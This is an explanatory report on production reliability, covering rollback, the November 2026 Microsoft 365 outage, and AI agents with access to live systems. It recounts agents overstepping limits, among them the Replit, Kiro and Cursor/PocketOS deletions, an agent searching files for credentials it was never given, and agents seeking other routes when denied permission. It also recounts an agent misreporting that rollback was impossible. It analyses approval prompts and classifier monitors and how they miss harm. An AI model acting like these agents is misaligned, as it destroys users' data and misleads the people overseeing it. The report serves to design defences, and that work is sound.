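Engineers should normally try rollback first, even if it may not work. Suppose rollback takes 5 minutes, while writing, testing and deploying a fix takes 60. If rollback has a probability *p* of ending the outage, trying it first takes 5 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes on average. This is less than 60 whenever *p* is above about 8%. In practice, the case for rollback is even stronger, because one engineer can start on the fix while another rolls back.

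The calculation assumes that a failed rollback does no harm. A team should roll forward if the old version can't read the current data or has a security flaw that attackers are using. Rolling forward may also be better when the fault is very old. If a team makes 20 changes a week, a version from 16 weeks ago lacks 320 changes, and other systems may now depend on some of them.

A fix is a new change and can contain a new fault, so it still needs a test and at least a brief canary. An agent may write the fix within minutes, but that doesn't shorten the time needed to see how it behaves under real traffic.

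### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in the Microsoft 365 office suite, lost access to their mailboxes, and people in 74 countries had trouble with Microsoft 365 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. If everyone had been cut off throughout, the outage would have used up 33 months of the error budget for a 99.9% objective.

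The fault was in a Windows update that Microsoft had made for its network gateway servers, through which requests reach Exchange Online and other services. Microsoft installed the update in July, and it ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. Under heavy load, though, many tasks on a server waited for the same lock, which used up processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

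The update had passed its load tests, but those tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The problem was worse on newer machines, where more cores compete for the lock. A staged rollout could not easily have exposed it either, because the load needed to trigger it didn't occur until November.

Microsoft's final report, published on 20 November (Microsoft, 2026), lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers available, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had attributed the capacity loss of nearly 14% to an unrelated fault the day before. The Teams traffic had moved automatically about 15 hours before the outage, which Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes as routine. Microsoft considers the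 combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

Three ordinary conditions can together have this effect even when no two of them would. In an invented example, 100 servers each carry one unit of traffic and freeze above 1.3 units. With 14 servers out of service, the others carry 1.16 units each. If Teams adds 10 units in total, the load rises to 1.28 units per server, which is still safe. If the daily peak adds another 5 in total, the load reaches 1.34 and servers begin to freeze.

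Automatic rerouting then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the healthy ones, which pushed them over the limit too. In the example, the load on each server passes 2.6 units once half of the remaining 86 have frozen. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one region did not work, and Exchange Online was too large to switch to a different gateway.

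Rerouting is a good response when a few machines break for separate reasons, and it brought some relief in the July incident that the University of Toronto recorded. It is dangerous when load is causing the failures. Servers can instead refuse requests beyond a safe limit. In the example, 86 servers each limited to 1.3 units would have turned away about 3% of the traffic and handled the rest.

Restarting the servers didn't help for long, because waiting requests overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Microsoft said that its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted by Constantin, wrote that the bug was several months old, so "our normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags" could not revert it quickly. Flighting is Microsoft's term for releasing a change to successive groups.

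Lamanna's explanation fits how these tools work. After three months, the recent versions that a team keeps ready for rollback are likely to contain the same defect. Stopping a rollout doesn't help once the change is fully deployed. A flag would have helped only if the July code had its own flag and that flag still worked, and engineers would first have had to find the faulty code.

Instead, Microsoft rolled forward with a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. Engineers began to install it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. They brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe, and webmail worked normally worldwide by 14:17. Some customers recovered earlier. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that its author's email returned at about 10:00,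 after nearly 18 hours.

Microsoft kept monitoring the service and clearing delayed email, and declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November, 12 hours after the disruption ended. Office Watch had told readers after the preliminary report that no email was lost, but the final report revealed that some messages had bounced and never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

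Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* also reports Microsoft's denial that AI caused the outage. If the denial is accurate, it rules out a mistake by an AI agent. The known causes could have happened without one, since the tests used the wrong machines and the automatic response to failure made this failure worse. Microsoft's planned repairs run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date yet.

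## Agents that act directly on production systems

Code review, tests and staged rollouts protect production only if a change goes through them. An agent that holds a credential for a live system can bypass all three. A credential is a password, key or token that a system uses to check who is making a request and what that person or program may do.

Suppose the online shop's database is running out of space, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent could write a program that removes old records and open a pull request. A colleague, the tests or a canary could then catch a mistake. But if the agent has the database password, it can instead run one command that deletes every order from before January. The database checks that the password is valid and that the account may delete orders, then deletes them. Nobody has read the command or tested it on a copy of the database, and no canary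 limits it to the first 1% of orders. Reinstalling an older version of the code won't restore the orders.

People with such passwords have always been able to do the same damage. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company Railway thinks agents add to the risk because they work faster and take more steps than people, and because they act on an interpretation of the task that can drift from what the person meant.

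An agent can also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop can often read the files there, including saved tokens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent 12 days in July 2025 building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. It also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

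The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reports. Such statements are weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. After a deletion, an engineer should check the logs and try the backups, whatever the agent writes about them.

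Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, NDTV reports.

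The main missing control was separation between the development and production environments. The code freeze was only an instruction, which an agent can fail to follow. If the agent's credential had given it access only to the development database, the same command could not have reached the live data.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four unnamed people. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, who did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

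Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that someone had incorrectly set up a role (a named set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

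The newspaper also reported a second incident, saying that another Amazon agent had contributed to an AWS outage. Amazon called this claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The accounts of the December interruption conflict less than they first appear to, because Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that the broad permissions were at fault, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment too. But the agent's choice to delete it also mattered, because an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, objected that the company was blaming its engineers to protect a product.

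Narrow credentials would have prevented the deletion, and a second approver might have. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company lost its production database on Friday, 24 April 2026, and its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data on Railway.

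By Crane's account, events went as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
3. The token gave access to everything in the account, including production.
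4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the backups stored with the volume disappeared too. All this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

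The deleted data could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups for every customer. The deletion had only made the backups appear unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that PocketOS had its data back two days later. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

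Crane and Railway still disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they were all "effectively root", meaning that they allowed everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. None of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, such as managing web addresses, but one limited to the staging environment would have protected production.

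Railway already had a safeguard for volumes deleted through its dashboard, which stayed recoverable for 48 hours. A deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once, because Railway assumed that such requests came from scripts that engineers had written and checked. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups.

### Controls that still work when an agent makes a mistake

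Each of the three agents took a destructive step that nobody had requested. Better instructions might have prevented some of these steps, but the controls below limit the damage even when an agent ignores or misreads its instructions.

| Control | How it limits the damage | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Credentials for a test copy do not open live data | Replit |
| Narrow credentials | The agent can perform only the actions its task needs | AWS and PocketOS |
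| Delayed deletion | The data remains recoverable for a set period | PocketOS |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | Deleting the data leaves the copies intact | PocketOS's own backups, though Railway had others |
| Second approver | A person who did not start the task checks a dangerous step | AWS |

A narrow credential helps only if the agent cannot find a broader one. Engineers should therefore keep long-lived tokens out of files that agents can read, and issue a temporary token for each task. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens. To set it up, a person logs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent may access.

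*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, explains that Google does not let its agents use the standing credentials of the engineers who run them. Each agent has its own identity and gets permissions only when it needs them. Tools that agents use must also support a dry run, which predicts what an action would do without performing it.

To move traffic away from a group of machines, an agent at Google must send a request to a separate control system. The system checks that the action relates to an open incident, that the remaining machines can handle the load and that no conflicting action is under way. It applies the same rules to requests from people. The capacity check would stop an agent with a convincing but wrong diagnosis from overloading the remaining machines, because it relies on measured capacity rather than the agent's reasoning.

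### Why approval prompts weaken with repetition

Many coding agents also show approval prompts, where the user allows or refuses a command. Wu and colleagues found in their survey that developers who review code carefully often approve these commands without looking at them closely.

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of the prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

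An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

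The testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems, so engineers may reject dangerous commands more often in production work. Still, about five out of six testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts would help, but it would not make reviewers reliable.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are text commands that control a computer.

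Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second AI model approve or block each risky action. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A fast check blocks any doubtful action, and a slower check then reviews each block. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

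In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the model, 110 dangerous commands would still have passed, so adding an inattentive person to the automatic check would have helped little.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

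The automatic check also makes mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real use. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request, for example, does not authorise it to overwrite the pull request's history.

Suppose a company's agents run 20,000 commands a day, and one in 100,000 is a destructive mistake, or about 73 mistakes a year. At the rates in the experiment, people would let through about 63 of them and auto mode about 8. The company would still need permissions and backups that can withstand those 8. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode on.

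For these rarer approvals, the request should give the person something to check. "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" is easy to approve without checking. Approving carelessly is harder if the prompt shows that the volume holds the live database and two million orders, and the person has to type the database's name. Crane wants vendors to require this kind of confirmation through a step that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by email or text message.

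### Brandwine's case for permissions and accountability

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that companies rely too much on repeated approvals. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his interview with The Register. Brandwine compares an approver to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, responds less carefully and may miss a real emergency. He says people who approve an agent's actions also start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

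Brandwine would instead keep one person accountable for an agent's work from start to finish. Agents at Amazon have their own identities, so a log shows that an agent acted on behalf of Eric, when previously it might have shown only that Eric acted. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Because agents don't fear losing their jobs, the aim is to make people think about how they set them up.

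Accountability comes after the damage, so Amazon combines it with several layers of permissions. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates a narrower set for each task. Brandwine says none of this is foolproof. An agent told to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission to delete, it may try to do so another way. Amazon got much better results by also telling the agent why the action was forbidden, such as that it would harm production.

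That example closely resembles what the Financial Times reported about Kiro, and it weakens Amazon's claim that AI's involvement in the Cost Explorer incident was a coincidence. If agents tend to choose such destructive repairs, giving an agent an overly broad role is more dangerous than giving an engineer the same role.

Other companies have taken similar positions. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud had said in April that security work was moving to AI systems that people oversee without approving each step. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for building a company's accumulated judgment into its AI systems. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that merely putting a person in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". The newsletter Resilient Cyber had also questioned whether approval prompts were a meaningful control when users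 accepted 93% of them. Google, Microsoft and IBM sell AI products and will sell more if agents need less supervision, but the experiment with testers supports the same criticism.

In a survey that IBM (2026) published on 8 June, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. A person can reasonably be held accountable for an agent only if they have the power to limit its permissions and stop it.

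Amazon also still uses approvals. It added peer review after the Cost Explorer interruption, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the company also added reviews by senior engineers after outages in its retail business. These reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument if they apply only to a few important changes. An engineer can study two production changes a day but will soon stop reading approval prompts if 200 arrive each day.

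### From reports to direct changes

A team can give an agent more freedom in steps, much as a staged rollout gives a new version more users. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes four steps for automated workflows. Suppose the online shop wants an agent to cancel duplicate orders:

1. **Report-only.** The agent lists the orders that it considers duplicates and changes nothing.
2. **Staged.** It prepares the exact cancellations, and staff inspect them. This step tests the agent's judgment.
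3. **Shadow evaluation.** It carries out cancellations in a disposable copy of the order system. This tests how the real process behaves, for example whether two agents running at once cancel both copies of an order.
4. **Direct writes.** It cancels live orders.

GitHub recommends the third step only when a preview can't show whether the process works. It also advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it, because reconstructing it later from logs is unreliable. When the team compares predictions with what happened to the orders, it should count only corrections from trusted sources, because another automated edit might otherwise be taken as proof that the agent was right.

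An agent that proposes 300 cancellations without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 1%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 attempts. At 50 cancellations a day, that would be one wrong cancellation every two days. The shop can probably accept this if staff can restore an order within the hour, but it should not accept the same rate for deleting customers' accounts.

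Google uses a similar scale for agents that respond to incidents:

| Level | What the agent may do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond automatic monitoring | Investigates, decides and acts |
| 1 | Investigate and suggest a cause | Chooses and carries out the repair |
| 2 | Propose a repair and carry it out once approved | Approves each repair |
| 3 | Repair well-defined problems without approval | Handles unfamiliar problems |
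| 4 | Manage a whole incident, including a second attempt if a repair fails | Sets the limits and can stop the agent |

An agent's level can change from one action to the next. Moving traffic away from some machines may be safe at night but dangerous at the daily peak. If Google's control system detects a higher risk, it lowers the request from level 3 to level 2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

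### Agents as first responders

On-call engineers take turns answering alarms at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that companies set these alarms to ration human attention, and he wants agents to answer them first. Teams are reluctant to wake an engineer for weak signals, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times, so they ignore them. An agent could investigate every signal, close false alarms, propose repairs as pull requests and call a person only for something new, with the evidence ready. Tane is building a company on this idea, but he suggests a low-risk first trial in which an agent can read the monitoring data for one noisy alarm and its conclusions are compared with the engineers' for two weeks.

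Lorin Hochstein replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to fix many problems, but worries about complex incidents that they try and fail to fix, making them worse before people join in. Those people then have to understand the original fault, everything the agents have changed and why the agents are still acting, perhaps while the agents undo their repairs. Hochstein compares this to aircraft accidents in which the unexpected behaviour of automated controls contributed to the disaster.

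The measured results are best where agents only help people investigate. In controlled comparisons at Google, a tool that gives the on-call engineer a likely cause cut the average time to end the harm by 10%. Dashboards that automatically gather the evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they supported. Google's AI Operator can also carry out repairs, though it needs approval for critical operations and acts alone only on minor problems. It has worked on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often it was right.

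At Anthropic, an agent responds first when the systems that build and test code fail. The company's article *Claude on call* reports that the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running, and the agent traced this to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning. An engineer turned the flag off, and the agent confirmed the repair three minutes later. Most of the agent's own fixes are pull requests that an engineer reviews. The article does not compare the agent's speed or accuracy with people's.

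Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running, is more cautious in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (QCon London, 2026), finding the model extremely good at reading logs but still weak at telling a cause from a coincidence. In the talk's description, Palcuie writes that Claude sometimes finds a problem faster than an engineer and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior".

Test results for agents that carry out repairs vary widely with the conditions. *SREGym* (2026) gave agents one problem at a time in a running system. The agents diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the problems and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. The agent with the highest repair rate could undo a failed repair before trying another. Irrelevant background faults made every agent worse at diagnosis.

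*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the task more like a bad day in production by introducing about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes, and the test prompted the agent every two minutes to read the alarms and act. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alarms and finding causes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A program with fixed rules and no AI model came second. In one run, Claude Code found the right service but tried three other repairs before the correct rollback, which came too late.

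Some agents also left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. Tian and colleagues compared how many users' requests failed or were slow with and without an agent's intervention. With the model Kimi K2.5, five of nine agents made things worse, in one case by 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1%. Both are low-cost models, and stronger ones may do much better. The faults were also unusually frequent and brief, and the researchers did not test human engineers, who might struggle too. The results still support Hochstein's concern that repairs can make an incident worse, especially when several faults overlap.

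Google has an emergency control that lets engineers pause every agent's actions, block new ones or withdraw permission to act without approval, but people still have to understand the system they have taken over. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that cannot keep up with the growth of the systems, and want engineers to design limits for agents instead. But in Hochstein's scenario, people take over when the incident is too hard for the agents, and engineers who rarely repair anything may not be ready. A team can reduce that risk by having engineers handle some real incidents and rehearse others without agents. It can also allow an agent only one reversible repair, such as turning off a feature flag, before it has to call a person.

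## Whether agent-written changes fail more often

Public studies disagree about whether a change is more likely to fail when an agent writes it. Some find that teams revert, or undo, agent-written changes slightly less often, while others find that these changes are followed by more bug fixes. There is better evidence that agents lead teams to make many more changes, so total failures can rise even if each change is no riskier than before.

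### What a fair comparison needs

A good study would label each change by its author, compare changes of similar size and risk, and follow them until they caused an incident or the team reverted them.

Many agent-written changes carry no label. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests that edit infrastructure as code, the files that define servers and networks. It classified 38,621 of them as the work of agents, and in 72% of those the agent's role was not disclosed. A study that relied on disclosure would count these undisclosed changes as human work, which would hide part of any difference in failure rates between agents and humans.

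Developers who work without AI are also becoming rare. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's DORA programme, which surveys software teams, put AI adoption at 90% in 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, had trouble measuring how AI affects developers' speed because the keenest users would no longer work without it, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

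A longer change has more places for a fault. In the infrastructure study, the median human-written pull request changed 71 lines, while the median was 247 for disclosed agents and 302 for undisclosed ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analysed 1,210 bug fixes by five agents and found that differences between the agents in the number of code-quality problems largely disappeared once it adjusted for the amount of code changed. But researchers can adjust too much. If an agent writes 250 lines for a job that a person would do in 70, the extra lines and their faults should count against the agent.

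It is harder to compare agent-written and human-written changes that carry the same risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that picks out low-risk changes and reviews them automatically. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that gap probably comes from the selection. If agents get the low-risk work and people get the rest, agents will look much safer regardless of who writes better code. In *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*, Toub (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers kept the complex work on .NET, the company's software platform, and gave the agent more bounded tasks.

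Some companies trace incidents to the changes that caused them, including ING and the large company in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026). If 2.4% of human-written changes cause an incident, as at ING, and the true rate for agents is a fifth higher, a study needs about 14,000 changes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the studies below traces incidents to changes labelled as agent-written or human-written. They count reverts and bug fixes instead, but a team may revert a harmless change because its plans have changed, or repair a serious failure without reverting anything.

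### Three separate claims

People who say that agents cause more failures may mean that agents' code has more defects, that agents produce more changes, or that overloaded reviewers let more defects through. Each of these affects a different term in the formula for the number of faulty changes that go live, *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of changes a team makes, *d* is the share that are faulty, and *c* is the share of faulty changes that review and tests catch.

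| Invented example | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Faulty changes that go live | Per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| More defects per change | 1,000 | 15% | 90% | 15 | 15 |
| More changes | 2,000 | 10% | 90% | 20 | 10 |
| Weaker review | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 2,000 | 15% | 80% | 60 | 30 |

Weaker review raises the number of failures per change even if the code is no worse, so a rise in incidents per pull request doesn't show that agents write worse code than people. If the number of pull requests doubles, total incidents also double even when the rate stays the same.

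### Whether each change has more defects

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-generated and human-written C++ changes at Google, taken from a data set of 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026. The data set relies on Google's records of which parts of the code its AI tools generate as engineers work. AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones and received 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before merging. However, engineers reverted merged AI-generated changes only about 0.9 times as often as merged human-written ones.

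Google's AI-generated changes may have started with more faults, which review and tests then caught. The changes were also longer, with a median of 89 lines against 33, which could explain some of the extra comments. The ratios are not adjusted for such differences, and they combine agents' work with simple code completion. Google also sells AI coding tools, though its researchers did report an unfavourable result that reverts would not reveal. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more for mostly AI-generated functions than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

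Results from public projects vary by agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found reverts after 11.5% of those written by humans, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human one. However, Kraishan counted any revert that touched the file a pull request had changed most, so some of these reverts may have undone somebody else's work. Most of the agents' pull requests also came from projects that supplied no human-written ones, and those projects may revert changes at a different rate.

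Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, avoided the second problem by comparing agents and people within the same projects. They looked for pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one, and used an AI model to confirm each match. They had first tested the model's judgments against people's. Within 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 agent-written changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human-written ones. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

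This is the clearest evidence that agents' changes have more defects, but the researchers did not match the changes for size or difficulty. The changes also date from June 2025 or earlier, and developers have since moved to much more capable models. Kraishan's sample, which ends in July 2025, has the same limitation.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) used newer data, from May 2025 to May 2026, and tracked individual lines of code in 182 public projects. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. After adjusting for project and file type, agents' lines needed bug fixes about 1.5 times as often as humans' lines. Agents' code also had slightly more security weaknesses per line. When changes for any reason were counted, the two groups' lines were about equally likely to be modified. The estimated revert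 rate for agents was 1.42 times the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate could be well below or well above the human one.

The result for bug fixes depends partly on how researchers identify them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the designs of five earlier studies to the same 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects. When the researchers followed Xia and Miller's design and identified bug fixes mainly by keywords, agents' code needed fixes 0.68 times as often as human code. When language models identified the fixes, agents' code needed them 1.37 times as often. Neither difference was statistically significant. Keyword rules can mistake a formatting correction for a bug fix because its description begins with "fix". Xia and Miller's own rules matched human labels much better than the keyword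 rules in this comparison did, so the comparison casts doubt on their result without refuting it.

Rahman and colleagues also corrected for the language models' errors. After that correction, bug fixes made up 24.8% of the modifications to code from agents supervised by a developer, 26.1% of those to Devin's code and 23.1% of those to code written by people, with overlapping margins of error.

A few large changes can also distort a comparison of lines. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines in this data set. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that people modified or replaced Devin's code sooner than human code. The number fell to three when the researchers accounted for the similarity of lines from the same project.

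Agents did better than people in some studies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people and traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. Agents introduced bugs less often, but the difference was negligible. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that could break other programs relying on the code in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. These percentages don't measure how often other programs actually broke.

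*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined the last edit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that edit a third as often as its share of all edits would predict. However, the last edit may have been unrelated to the bug. The measure also omits bugs that agents fixed, and in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent made about 70% of the fixes to its own changes.

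CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 470 pull requests and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues include its press release among their sources. An issue that a reviewer raises before merging may be trivial, and the author can still fix it, so this figure is weak evidence about failures in production.

The data do not establish that agents' changes fail more often than people's. The studies of bug fixes give some reason to expect that agents' changes will need more small repairs, but the larger studies of reverts find no consistent difference. The choice of agent and the kind of task seem to matter at least as much as whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

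### Whether more changes cause more failures in total

The best evidence on totals comes from a medium-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A study by He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

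The researchers estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts per change fell by about 22%, but total reverts rose by 40%. A company may accept that in return for 80% more changes, but its customers notice the total. Bug-fix pull requests rose even faster, to 2.6 times as many as before. The researchers couldn't determine whether those requests fixed old faults or new ones, and they did not measure incidents.

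*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), which is based on a simulation, recommends that studies of AI adoption report the total number of failures alongside standard measures such as the failure rate. It also warns that if agents weaken tests, the measured failure rate may fall while more defects reach production.

The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers. Faros found that as AI adoption rose from low to high, incidents per month increased by 57.9%, incidents per pull request by 242.7% and bugs per pull request by 28.7%.

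The incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose to 1.58 times their earlier level and incidents per pull request rose to 3.43 times, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports a 16.2% rise in the rate of merged pull requests. The figures may be averages over different sets of teams, or may give small teams as much weight as large ones. The bug figures are more consistent, since 54% more bugs per developer and 28.7% more per pull request imply about 20% more pull requests. None of the figures separates agents' changes from people's, and teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ in other ways, such as growing faster.

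A survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, found that 81% of the senior engineering leaders questioned had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). In July and August 2026, it questioned 300 leaders at large US and British companies that develop critical software.

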